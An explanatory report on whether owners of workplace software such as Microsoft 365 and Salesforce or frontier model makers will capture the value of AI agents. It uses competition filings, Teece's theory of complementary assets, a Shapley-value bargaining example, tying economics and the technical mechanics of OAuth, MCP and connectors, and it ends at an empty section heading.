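# Who controls AI agents' access to workplace software, and what it means for market concentration and power

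## What AI agents need from workplace software

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks in several steps, using other programs on a user's behalf. In offices, agents sort files, draft reports, write email and update business records. Most of the material they work on is in software that a few firms run, chiefly Microsoft, Google and Salesforce. Competition authorities, AI companies and the owners of office software disagree about whether most of the profit and power that agents create will go to the owners of that software or to the companies with the best AI models.

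Even aEven a routine contract renewal can require an agent to use several kinds of workplace software. Suppose a sales manager at a company of a few hundred people asks an agent to renew a customer's yearly contract. The agent has to find the email thread in which the customer asked for a lower price, and the signed contract, which gives the current price and notice period. It needs the customer record to see what the customer has bought and who has authority to sign. It checks the calendar for a half hour when the manager could discuss the terms. Then it drafts the new contract and a covering email, and sends both once the manager approves. If the finance director wrote in a chat channel last week that nobody may offer more than 5% off, an agent that cannot read that channel might offer 10%.

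The company in this example uses Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription package of office software, and keeps its customer records with Salesforce.

| What the agent needs | Product in the example company | Firm that runs it | Common alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email thread | Outlook | Microsoft | Gmail |
| Signed contract | SharePoint | Microsoft | Google Drive, Box, Dropbox |
| Customer record | Salesforce | Salesforce | HubSpot, Microsoft Dynamics |
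| Discount limit in the chat | Teams | Microsoft | Slack (owned by Salesforce) |
| Free slot | Outlook calendar | Microsoft | Google Calendar |
| Drafting and sending | Word, Outlook | Microsoft | Google Docs, Gmail |
| Permission to see and do all this | Entra ID | Microsoft | Okta |

Each row is an *integration surface*, a place where an agent can read an organisation's information or act on it. The *surface owner* is the firm that runs the surface and sets the terms of access. Microsoft owns six of the seven surfaces. The *work context* is everything the agent must know to do this job in this company, including messages, files, meetings, people and permissions. An agent usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. Often the customer can use a *connector*, a ready-made link to another product's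 API, instead of programming one. Although the company owns its contracts and emails, Microsoft decides which APIs give access to them, what those APIs return and what they cost.

Sending the letter requires more than the read access needed to find the thread. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), considers an AI assistant an agent once it can plan actions and work on outside systems with little or no human involvement. The opinion quotes the French data protection regulator's definition, which includes changing and deleting data as well as reading it. A surface owner can therefore let an outside agent read the mailbox but refuse to let it send.

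Workplace AI agents depend on four layers of industry. The first is chips and cloud computing, where Nvidia designs processors and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. The second is models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known firms that train them. The third is the agent itself, a product such as ChatGPT, Claude Cowork, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the fourth is the integration surface. Google is active in all four layers and has its own chips. Microsoft has a cloud, a line of models, an agent and an office suite. OpenAI and Anthropic make models and agents, but must reach most work context through other companies' products. A newcomer can rent a model instead of training one, and Amazon's Bedrock service alone offers more than 100. For that reason, the Autorité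 considers an agent fairly easy to launch but much harder to grow.

### The two theses

The surface thesis is that surface owners will take most of the gains. One of the plainest statements of it is a 3 June 2026 submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, which was investigating Microsoft's business software. The submission came from an AI company identified only as Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026). The company argued that an AI tool at work is "only as useful as the work context" that it can reach and use. British organisations often keep that context in Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the other Microsoft products in the table. The submission cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office suites sold to enterprises, and a CMA range of 20 to 30 million users in UK organisations. These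 customers cannot easily leave, because their staff know the software, their clients use the same file formats and their agreements typically run for at least three years.

Microsoft also sells its own agent, Copilot, and so has a reason to keep the best access for itself. The submission's main example is Work IQ, the Microsoft service that supplies Copilot with organisational context. The submission states that many of the ways an outside agent could use Work IQ require the customer to hold a Copilot licence. If so, the sales manager's employer might prefer a rival's agent for its renewals and still have to pay Microsoft for Copilot. This is the strongest case for the surface thesis, because Microsoft gains even when the rival's model is better. A better model makes the context more valuable, so Microsoft can charge more for it. Economists call something like the mailbox a complementary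 asset, which an inventor needs in order to make money from an invention but does not own.

The anonymous company competes with Copilot and wants the CMA to force Microsoft to open its interfaces, so its account of the harm needs checking. But it is probably right that context is valuable, because Microsoft, which controls those interfaces, says so too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that at work "nearly every task depends on organizational context", and offered this as the reason to buy Copilot.

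"Only as useful as" still overstates the case, because a weak model with access to the whole mailbox can misread the notice period. Some useful work also needs very little from the office suite. Coding agents work in a developer's own files, and Claude Cowork can rename, sort and summarise documents on a user's computer. The submission cites an estimate by Anthropic that language models could in theory do 90% of office and administrative tasks, while actual use covers less than 40%. Missing context may explain part of that gap, as may caution, habit and the time companies take to change how they work.

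Office suites give their owners access to users' attention as well as their data. A sales manager working in Outlook sees the Copilot button all day, even if a rival's agent is better at reading the thread. One respondent to the Autorité's public consultation wrote that the main obstacle for conversational agents is often access to "distribution surfaces", meaning places where people come across an agent, rather than the ability of the model. Microsoft 365 is both a distribution surface and a source of the information agents use, so a rule that opened only the data would leave Microsoft's distribution advantage in place.

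The rival view, the model thesis, is that the best model will win users and software owners will then give it access. Suppose one agent gets the renewal right the first time and another produces a draft that the manager has to rewrite. Staff will ask for the first agent, and their employer will ask Microsoft to let it in. A surface owner that refuses makes its own product worse for paying customers.

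Microsoft (2026) made part of this argument to the CMA a day after the anonymous submission. It wrote that customers choose its products because they work with everything else the customer owns, and that a closed platform would undermine that. It said Google, Anthropic and Salesforce can build on the same APIs that Microsoft itself uses. It also pointed to its support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard started by Anthropic for connecting AI models to data and tools. It cited ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and Gemini's more than 900 million monthly users as proof that no company has locked up the market. Microsoft was trying to avoid regulation, and its claim about the APIs is hard to reconcile with the anonymous company's claim about Work IQ, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete.

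The success of firms without an office suite is better evidence for the model thesis. The Autorité de la concurrence observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have become important in the sector without controlling the whole chain. OpenAI did so by being first and distributing ChatGPT mainly itself. Anthropic spread through many channels, including connections to Slack and Microsoft 365. But Anthropic's case could also support the surface thesis, since those connections run through products whose owners set the terms.

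A model maker's bargaining power with surface owners depends largely on how far ahead its model is and how long it stays there. A maker with a large, lasting lead could charge surface owners for its model, because their own agents would look poor without it. The Autorité finds that in some cases the underlying model no longer decides the competition between agents, and that they can then compete on the quality of their answers, which also depends on the agent's other functions. Where models are nearly interchangeable, access to the mailbox is scarcer than a good model.

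### Use, profit and the power to set terms

Both camps cite market shares, but these mostly measure the wrong thing. The Autorité reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It counts assistants that only converse as agents, and it took the figure from the press. The figure matches data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) reports those data as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and around 10.3% for Claude. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) describes these as shares of monthly users. By that measure, someone who asks Gemini for a recipe once a month counts the same as a sales manager who has an agent handle every renewal.

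Microsoft is not among the three leaders, despite its hold on office software. This is weaker evidence against the surface thesis than it appears, because the count mixes private use with work. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* draws the opposite conclusion from the same data: ChatGPT is losing share because its rivals own search engines, office suites and operating systems. This explanation fits Gemini well but not Claude, which was also gaining share even though its maker owns none of these.

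Share of use is also a poor guide to share of profit. According to Nolan, 13% of Claude's users pay, the highest rate among the assistants that Sensor Tower compared. In March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 18 users, though this ratio and Claude's come from different counts. Even paying users may be unprofitable, because every request uses computing power, and an agent that takes a dozen steps to handle a renewal uses far more than a chatbot that answers once. An AI company can lose money despite having many users, while a surface owner whose own agent has few users earns a steady fee from other companies' agents.

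A firm has the power to set terms if it can decide who gets access, to what and at what price, and it can have this power with hardly any share of AI use. In *Tear Down Data Silos!*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng describes a software vendor that stored his team's customer data and wanted over $20,000 for an API key to access it. He points out that much of the value of agents comes from joining records that different vendors hold, such as a click on an email in one system and a purchase in another. A single vendor can therefore hold up the whole job. In the renewal example, Salesforce runs the system in one of the table's seven rows, and without access to it the agent cannot identify who can sign.

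Model makers also set terms. An agent developer that rents a model through an API depends on the supplier for performance, updates and price, and some suppliers forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. Governments can overrule the supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered that all non-US nationals lose access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A European company that relied on one of those models to handle renewals would have had that work disrupted, even though its mailbox still worked.

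### Evidence that would separate the theses

Companies that already run Microsoft 365 and could buy either Copilot or an outside agent offer a more useful comparison than worldwide totals, which cannot settle whether the surface thesis or the model thesis is right. If these companies choose Copilot even when their staff find the outside agent better at the work, that would lend considerable support to the surface thesis. The support would be stronger if vendors of outside agents had to pay the surface owner for access, and if the price rose as their agents improved. The model thesis would gain support if these companies kept paying for outside agents even though their suite includes an assistant, or if a surface owner tried to shut out a rival and had to back down because customers objected. Gemini's growth provides little evidence for either thesis because Google has both a frontier model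 and an office suite.

A surface owner may welcome outside agents while the market is young and tighten the terms once customers depend on them, so the terms it sets when contracts and API terms come up for renewal are better evidence than its current openness or promises. BTW Media's account of the French opinion also distinguishes formal access from equivalent access, because an outside agent may connect through documented interfaces and still face more complicated permissions and data formats than the agent built into the suite. An outside agent that can open the email thread but cannot see the chat channel has formal access, but it will still offer the customer 10%.

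Regulation may make the result harder to interpret. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules of conduct. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. If the CMA then makes Microsoft open its interfaces, the later success of outside agents in British offices will be poor evidence that the best model gets access without regulatory help.

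## Who profits when the model and the workplace data are both needed

Long before AI agents, economists asked why firms that invent an important product often earn less from it than firms that arrive later. David Teece gave the best-known answer in a 1986 article, which he later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. He argues that who profits depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things the product needs.

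### Teece's framework

Appropriability is how well an innovator can stop others from copying the innovation. Teece describes it as tight when the technology is hard to copy or the law protects it well, and loose when the technology has almost no protection. Coca-Cola's syrup formula is an example of the first. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, is an example of the second, because anyone who has read a description can use it. Teece regards tight appropriability as the exception. Patents protect less than inventors hope, since rivals can often design around them at modest cost. Know-how that engineers can write down also spreads faster than skill they learn by practice.

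David Teece sorts complementary assets by whether they and the innovation depend on each other. A *generic* asset, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, can serve many products with little alteration. An asset is *specialised* if the dependence is only in one direction, and *co-specialised* if it is mutual. Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped for it were co-specialised, because each needed the other.

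An innovator that needs only generic assets can hire them from many suppliers and keep most of the profit. Its prospects are much worse if its invention is easy to copy and the asset it needs is specialised and scarce, because the asset's owner can play it off against its imitators. Teece thinks an owner with a complete monopoly on the asset could conceivably take all the profit. Complementary assets matter little while firms are still trying out very different designs. Once buyers settle on one design, firms compete on price, and access to the assets becomes critical.

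His main case is EMI, a British company that made records and electronics. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals were not used to such sophisticated machines and needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide this, but two competitors, General Electric and Technicare, could. They also had good reputations with hospitals, and their engineers were able to work out how the scanner functioned and improve it. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979. That same year, the scanner business collapsed and EMI had to be rescued by another British firm, Thorn.

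EMI did not face a monopoly over hospital servicing, though. Teece thinks it could probably have partnered with a company like Siemens, and calls its failure to do so a strategic error. New US rules in 1977 also shrank the market by requiring government approval for expensive equipment. So we can learn little from the case about what an owner can charge for access. It is a better guide to what Microsoft could do with Copilot, because General Electric already had the complementary assets, imitated the invention and sold the whole product itself.

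For an AI agent, a company's mailbox is a specialised asset in Teece's sense, because the dependence is one-sided. The agent that renews the sales manager's contract needs the email thread, but Microsoft sold Outlook subscriptions for years without any agent. Microsoft can therefore hold out longer in negotiations than a model maker can. That would change if buyers came to expect a good agent with their office software, because a suite without one would start to lose customers.

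### Which asset is scarce in AI?

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They predict that a few firms will dominate the making of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The reason they give is control over six complementary assets:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run models for users
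- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- non-public training data
- the feedback from users that improves a model

Their paper is less settled about copying. It first argues that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new firms out for long. Later it cautiously concludes that the pioneers are well protected against copying for now, because much of the craft of training is tacit and firms can keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. The paper's best evidence is the leak of the weights of Meta's Llama in March 2023. Meta had meant to share the model only with approved applicants. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Free access to a good model evidently made entry easier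 without making the leading products replaceable.

Work context is not among the six assets. A model maker can't collect it in advance, as it can training data, because an agent has to read the current email thread each time it does a job. Azoulay and colleagues come closest when they note that the owners of browsers and messaging apps could make their preferred model the default and enrich its answers with users' browsing history. The owner of an office suite has the same two advantages, with far more useful information. But Azoulay and colleagues worry mostly about the firms that control foundation models, which they expect to confine newcomers to building applications on top, on terms like those of a smartphone app store. That is close to the model thesis. Teece's framework can support either thesis, depending on whether models or surfaces turn out to be harder to replace.

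Joshua Gans, an economist who has written a book on why incumbents often survive disruption, replied to the paper on his blog. He agrees that models will be hard to protect from copying, but doubts that today's complementary assets will be the ones that matter. In the 1990s, many people, including Gans, expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the last stretch of wire to each home. Regulators pushed to open those networks. The biggest winner was Google, which did not exist when those concerns began. Gans thinks Google won because it solved the internet's biggest problem, which was finding anything useful in so much information. He thinks the winner in AI will also be whoever solves its biggest problem, but says he does not know what that problem is.

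Gans's history supports his conclusion less firmly than he suggests. By his own account, the push to regulate the telephone companies largely succeeded. Google may have reached its users without paying for access partly because of that success, so the episode cannot show that the owners of the wires were harmless. His test is still useful for workplace agents. If their biggest problem is unreliable reasoning, a model maker is best placed to solve it, but if they mainly lack information, such as the discount limit that the finance director wrote in a chat channel, the surface owner already has it.

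Teece (2018) similarly argues in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* that firms that use AI need valuable complements to make money from it, such as plenty of good training data and a distinct product, because many of the techniques are open source. He also finds that the pioneers of widely useful technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value they create. If that holds for AI, customers will keep most of the benefit, and model makers and surface owners will divide the rest.

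### Dividing a surplus of 100

A bargaining example shows how much the surface owner's and the model maker's alternatives matter. Suppose the agent's work adds 100 a year, after computing costs, to what the office suite is already worth to the sales manager's employer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the employer pays the full 100 and the surface owner and the model maker divide it. Neither can earn any of it alone.

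The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to divide what the parties earn together. If the parties joined the group one at a time, each arrival would raise the amount the group could earn. A party's Shapley value is the average increase from its arrival, taken over all possible orders.

One owner and one model maker can arrive in two orders. In either order, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each gets 50 on average.

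If a second maker with an identical model joins, the three parties can arrive in six orders. The owner adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first and 100 in the other four, so it gets 400 ÷ 6, or 66.7. A maker adds 100 only if it arrives straight after the owner and before its rival, which happens in one order out of six, so each maker gets 100 ÷ 6, or 16.7.

If the second model is worse and yields only 80, the owner adds 100 in three orders, 80 in the order where it joins the weaker maker alone, and nothing in the other two, so it gets 63.3. The better maker adds 100 in one order and 20 in the two where the owner and the weaker maker have already joined, so it gets 23.3. The weaker maker gets 13.3. In general, if the second model yields *s*, the owner gets 50 + *s*/6, the better maker 50 − *s*/3 and the weaker maker *s*/6.

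A model maker does better if it can earn something without the owner. Suppose the only maker could sell the employer an agent worth 40 that works only with files on the manager's own computer. If the maker arrives first, it adds 40 and the owner then adds 60. If the owner arrives first, the owner adds nothing and the maker then adds 100. Averaged over the two orders, the maker gets 70 and the owner 30.

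The same reasoning applies to an owner with a model of its own. If that model yields 80 and the outside maker's yields 100, the owner gets 90 and the outside maker 10.

| Situation | Surface owner | Better or only outside maker | Second outside maker | If makers compete on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one maker | 50 | 50 | none | Does not apply |
| Two identical models | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Owner 100, makers 0 |
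| Second model yields 80 | 63.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | Owner at least 80, better maker at most 20 |
| Sole maker can earn 40 without the owner | 30 | 70 | none | Does not apply |
| Owner's own model yields 80 | 90 | 10 | none | Owner at least 80, maker at most 20 |

The last column shows a division that is harsher on the makers, who bid against each other for access by offering the owner ever larger shares. If their models are identical, they bid until neither keeps anything. If the better model yields 100 and the other yields 80, the weaker model's maker can offer the owner up to 80. The better model's maker has to match that, so it keeps at most 20, and less if the owner also bargains for part of that lead.

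The two methods differ most in what they give the maker whose model nobody uses. Under the Shapley value it still gets 13.3 or 16.7, which one can think of as a fee for staying available so that the owner never depends on a single supplier. Under price competition it gets nothing. Real negotiations probably fall somewhere in between. Price competition is the better guide where customers can switch models in an afternoon, as they can when they rent one through a cloud service. The Shapley value fits better where there are few firms, contracts are long and changing supplier takes months of engineering.

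Both methods leave out the cost of training the model, which the maker has already paid by the time it negotiates. A maker that keeps 20 a year from each customer may never recover that cost. If it leaves the market, the owner has fewer makers to choose from and the owner's share falls, so an owner that plans ahead has some reason to let makers keep enough to stay in business.

The example also assumes that one firm owns all the workplace data, but the contract renewal needs both Microsoft's mailbox and Salesforce's customer record. If the job is worth nothing without both, the two owners and the sole model maker each add 100 only when they join last, so each gets a third. Microsoft gets no more than Salesforce, even though it owns six of the seven surfaces. In practice, an agent could still draft the letter without the customer record, so Salesforce's share would be smaller.

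### Why would an owner shut rivals out?

In every row of the table, the owner earns at least as much by letting the best agent in as by refusing. An owner with no model of its own gets at least 30 instead of nothing, and one with its own model gets 90 instead of 80. This is a simple case of the single-monopoly-profit argument, which Chicago School lawyers and economists used from the 1950s onwards to question whether a monopolist gains anything by taking over a neighbouring market.

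*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in which a computer monopolist gains nothing by forcing customers to buy its punch cards, the paper cards that early computers read. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that needs one second of machine time and ten cards. The monopolist can rent out the machine at 90 cents a second and let the customer buy cards elsewhere for a cent each. If it instead forces the customer to buy its cards at 10 cents each, the cards alone cost $1, and it has to give the machine time away.

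*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2002) extends this argument to platforms in general. In its example, competing applications are worth $100 to each user of a games console, but a monopoly in applications would be worth only $70. A console maker that took over the applications and earned $20 per user from them would lose $10 per user overall, because it would have to cut the console's price by $30. By this reasoning, Microsoft should welcome the best agents and profit by charging more for Microsoft 365.

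Owners do sometimes open their systems to other firms. IBM published technical information about its personal computer in the early 1980s, and it estimated that other firms had at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the machine by mid-1983. Teece credits these products with much of the computer's success. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, also notes that platforms may use openness to set themselves apart from competitors, and that outside developers can make the system more valuable.

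However, Farrell and Weiser describe eight gaps in this argument. One involves charging different customers different prices. A surface owner may want to charge more to companies that get a lot out of AI, and selling them its own assistant at a high price is a convenient way to do it. An outside agent would undermine this pricing, even if it made the suite more valuable overall. Another gap arises when the owner cannot credibly promise fair terms. If developers expect the owner to demand most of their profit once they have built something useful, they may not build it, and both sides lose. The owner may also misjudge its interests. Farrell and Weiser report that business people often find it counterintuitive to help outside firms compete with their own products, and a manager responsible for Copilot sales might well feel the same way.

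Whinston identified a more general weakness in the Chicago argument, which assumed that the second market would stay competitive whatever the monopolist did. This assumption fails if firms in the second market have high fixed costs. A monopolist that commits to selling two products only as a package loses the profit on both whenever a customer goes elsewhere, so it sets a low price for the package. Its rival in the second market then sells less and may no longer cover its fixed costs. If the rival leaves, the monopolist can raise prices.

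Whinston found that when customers use two products together, the monopolist of the first does not profit from excluding a rival in the second if every use of the second requires the first. It earns more by letting the rival sell and charging more for its own product. Exclusion can be profitable if customers have an inferior alternative to the monopolised product, or if the rival's product has other uses. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI agents, since a company can leave Microsoft 365 for another suite, at a cost, and agents can also write software, which doesn't require access to a mailbox. Being shut out of office work would also make it harder for a rival to cover the very large fixed cost of training a frontier model, but one that earns enough from programmers could survive.

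*Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) shows that a package deal can work even if no rival leaves the market, provided that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose one customer values an office suite at 90 and another values it at 60. The owner charges both 60, which leaves the first customer 30 better off. A rival's messaging product is better than the owner's by 5, and using the same messaging product as the other customer is worth 10. If the owner then sells its suite and messaging product only as a package, for slightly more than 60, the first customer will buy it even if the rival gives its product away. The rival's advantage is worth at most 15 (5 for quality and 10 if the other customer also uses it), which is less than the 30 the first customer would lose by going without the suite. The second customer then buys the package too, because using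 the same messaging product as the first is worth more than the rival's lead of 5. Choi and colleagues apply this to Microsoft's sale of Teams with Office. The argument fits agents less well, because although an agent may improve as it learns from more users, Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether such effects would favour the largest firms.

The exception that matters most for workplace agents arises when a seller of a complementary product could later offer a substitute. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows how a monopolist can use tying to protect its existing monopoly in later years, as well as to extend it into a new market. As Choi and colleagues explain the model, a rival sells only the complementary product at first but could later enter the monopolist's own market. Tying can be worthwhile for the monopolist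 even at a short-term loss if it prevents that entry.

Netscape's web browser is the standard example of a complement that could threaten the platform it ran on. In the 1990s, a good browser made Microsoft's Windows operating system more useful. But the browser also had its own APIs. If developers had written programs for those instead of for Windows, customers would have cared less which operating system they used. A US court found that Microsoft saw this as a serious threat and campaigned to exclude the browser, and an appeals court affirmed the finding. Farrell and Weiser add that a new platform is easier to launch where independent complements already exist, because the newcomer does not have to build them too.

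Microsoft once feared that the browser would make Windows easier to replace, and an agent could do the same to the office suite. At first the agent makes Outlook more valuable by finding a customer's email thread in seconds. Later, a sales manager may give every instruction to the agent and seldom open Outlook. If the agent works equally well with another firm's mailbox, the employer can choose its next mail service on price. Microsoft would then risk losing the subscription as well as its share of the money from agents.

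In the bargaining example, that fear would justify excluding a better agent at a much lower level of risk if the owner has a decent assistant of its own. Suppose the suite earns its owner 200 a year from this employer, and admitting the outside agent creates some chance of losing all of it. An owner with no model gives up 50 by refusing a sole model maker, so refusing is more profitable only if the chance of losing the suite exceeds 25%. An owner whose own model yields 80 would earn 90 by admitting the agent, so it gives up only 10 by refusing, and refusing is more profitable once the chance exceeds 5%.

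The owner can benefit from having its own assistant even if customers don't use it. Carlton, Gans and Waldman (2010) showed in *Why Tie a Product Consumers Do Not Use?* that a monopolist may profit from including an unused product because doing so improves its position when it and its rival set prices. In the bargaining example, an assistant that yields 80 raises the owner's share from 50 to 90 even though the employer uses the outside agent. Low use of Copilot would therefore not by itself show that Microsoft had gained nothing from it.

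### What to measure

The first question is how replaceable the models are. That depends on how much more value the best agent provides than the next best when both do the same work in the same company with the same access. The comparison should include the software owner's own agent.

How easily a surface can be replaced depends mainly on what it costs an employer to switch. If switching suites would cost 30 of the 100 in value that the agent creates, the model maker can threaten to take the customer elsewhere. The Shapley value then gives the model maker 61.7, the present suite's owner 26.7 and the rival suite's owner 11.7. If switching would cost more than 100, even a very good agent would not be worth changing suites for, so the threat is empty and the model maker and present owner return to 50 each.

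How much a model maker can earn without an owner's permission depends on how well its agents can work around the owner, such as by operating the screen as a person would or using exported files. When there is only one model maker and one owner, every 10 that the maker could earn this way adds 5 to its share. Only routes that the owner cannot close should count in full. If Microsoft could switch off an export next month, the export would be worth little to a model maker negotiating with Microsoft today.

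## How an agent gets access to email and documents

To read the email thread in the contract renewal, an outside agent has to sign in to Microsoft 365, get permission, search the mailbox and pass a check on every request. Microsoft runs the software for each step. The sales manager's employer makes many decisions, such as which agents to allow, but it chooses among settings that Microsoft designed.

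### Signing in and getting permission

Suppose the employer wants to use Claude for renewals. When the manager connects Claude to Microsoft 365, Claude opens a sign-in page from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The manager enters a password there, so Claude never receives it. Entra ID then lists the permissions Claude is requesting. Once the manager agrees, Entra ID issues an access token, a temporary credential that Claude attaches to each request. This follows OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another on someone's behalf. Claude's access is *delegated*, meaning it can open only what the manager can open.

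Each token covers certain *scopes*, or kinds of access. With the scope Files.Read.All, for example, an agent can read every file that the user can open, but needs a different scope to send email. Microsoft writes the list of scopes, and a developer can't request one that isn't on it. The way an owner divides up access also matters, because a cautious company might turn down an agent that needed one folder of contracts but had to ask for every file the manager can open.

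For some scopes, an administrator has to approve the agent for the whole company, even if the employee has already agreed. Microsoft required this for an early version of Work IQ, Copilot's context service. Microsoft decides which scopes need approval and which settings a new customer starts with. In a company with a few hundred employees and one busy administrator, these defaults can determine whether an agent gets access. Copilot also needs an administrator to switch it on, but the company has no new firm to vet because Microsoft is already a supplier.

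### What an MCP client and server exchange

Once Claude has a token, it can request data through Microsoft Graph, the general API for Microsoft 365. Graph has hundreds of operations, and developers traditionally wrote code for each one they needed. MCP lets an agent find out, while it is working, what it may request. The *client* is the part of the agent that sends requests, and the *server* is a program that receives them and returns the data. Microsoft runs an MCP server for Work IQ, and an AI company can also write its own server that uses Graph.

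The client first looks up how to sign in at a standard address on the server. It then requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description of when to use it, and the details a request must include. The client passes this list to the AI model together with the manager's instructions. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, the client sends the request, and the server returns a result for the model to read. The model may then pick another tool, repeating the process until it has finished the job.

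Microsoft has reduced the hundreds of operations to ten general tools. Each tool works like a verb, and a path tells the server which item to use it on. Part of the renewal might look like this:

| What the agent does | Tool | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the manager's email | `fetch` | `/me/messages` |
| Reads a Teams chat | `fetch` | `/me/chats/{id}/messages` |
| Books a half hour in the calendar | `create_entity` | `/me/events` |
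| Sends the contract | `do_action` | `/me/sendMail` |

The model can use another tool, `get_schema`, to look up what a calendar entry must contain. The `ask` tool instead passes a question to Copilot and returns Copilot's answer, so the outside agent never reads the underlying messages.

The owner of a server also writes the descriptions that a model uses to choose its tools. In a preview version, Microsoft recommended its Copilot tool for "any user request that might require finding, searching, discovering, or locating information" in Microsoft 365. Wording this broad could lead Claude to use Copilot for the search even when Claude could have read the thread itself. Microsoft also warned developers that it might change the names of its preview tools and the details they require. MCP is an open standard, so anyone can build a client, but it does not oblige Microsoft to offer any particular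 tool.

### Searching live or keeping a copy

The manager's mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages. An agent can't usefully give the model all of them for every job, so it searches first and passes on only the relevant parts. Microsoft's Retrieval API does this for files. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026), it returns extracts from SharePoint, OneDrive (Microsoft's storage for individual users' files) and other systems the company has connected to Copilot. The developer can then send these extracts to any AI model along with the user's question.

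In a white paper on outside connectors, Microsoft describes two kinds. A live connector sends each search to Microsoft and gets results from the current files. A synced connector copies files or their text to the AI company's system in advance and indexes them there.

A copy is usually faster to search, because the agent doesn't have to wait for Microsoft's servers. The difference grows when one search leads to another, as when the email thread mentions a contract and the contract refers to an earlier discount. The AI company can also design the index to suit the job, for instance by storing Salesforce records and Outlook messages together so that one search finds everything about a customer. With live connectors, it has to rely on each owner's search and combine the results.

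But a copy goes out of date. It may be missing an email that arrived five minutes ago, or a recent change in who can read a file. If an administrator removes the sales manager from a folder of salary records at ten in the morning, and the connector next updates its copy at midnight, the agent could still quote from the folder for 14 hours. A live connector avoids this because Microsoft checks the manager's permissions at each request. A copy also gives hackers another place to steal the data from. Live searches reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the AI company still receives the extracts and may store them.

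An AI company can combine the two methods by searching its own copy and then checking with Microsoft that the user may still open each result. Microsoft recommends these checks in its white paper, and they solve most of the problem of outdated permissions. But the agent then needs Microsoft's cooperation for every search, even though the company has its own copy.

A surface owner can forbid copies in its terms, as Salesforce has done for much of the data in Slack, or limit requests so tightly that copying is impractical. Outside agents then depend on the owner's search. When Microsoft released a preview of its Chat API, which gives other programs answers from Copilot, it told developers that they would not need to export data or maintain their own index (Microsoft, 2025). This saves a small developer a lot of work, but it leaves the developer with no alternative if Microsoft raises its price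 or the search works badly.

An agent with permission to search may still get no results. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Retrieval API returns empty results* (beguem, 2026) describes the case of a developer who had a Copilot licence, active billing and an administrator's approval to access files. The API reported success but returned nothing, although SharePoint's ordinary search could find the files. The cause may have been a mistake in the developer's own setup. But an agent that searches for a signed contract and gets an empty result can't easily tell whether the contract is missing or the search has failed.

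### Sending the contract and keeping a record

Work IQ checks every request an agent makes, whether to read or to act, against a set of rules. These rules take account of the path, the type of operation, the user's identity and the content, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*. The employer could therefore let Claude read the manager's messages but refuse its requests to send any. Under this system an agent needs only a few broad OAuth permissions, and the rules set the detailed limits. This is simpler for developers, but the permissions approved at sign-in reveal less about what the agent can do. A change in the rules could stop it from sending email without changing its OAuth permissions.

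Microsoft also logs each request and can limit how often an agent makes them. The employer can use the log to find out which user's agent sent a contract with the wrong discount. Limits protect the service from overload, but they affect agents more than people, because an agent may make dozens of requests in the time a person takes to open one message. A limit that no employee would notice could slow an outside agent so much that staff stop using it.

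Another Microsoft product, Agent 365, lets companies monitor agents from Microsoft and other firms in one place. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since May. Registration is a poor measure of use, because a company can register an agent that nobody runs. If companies come to supervise all their agents through Agent 365, they will depend on Microsoft both for access to data and for oversight of its rivals' agents. A surface owner could also learn from such records which jobs customers give to rival agents, which would help it improve its own.

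### Does Copilot get better access?

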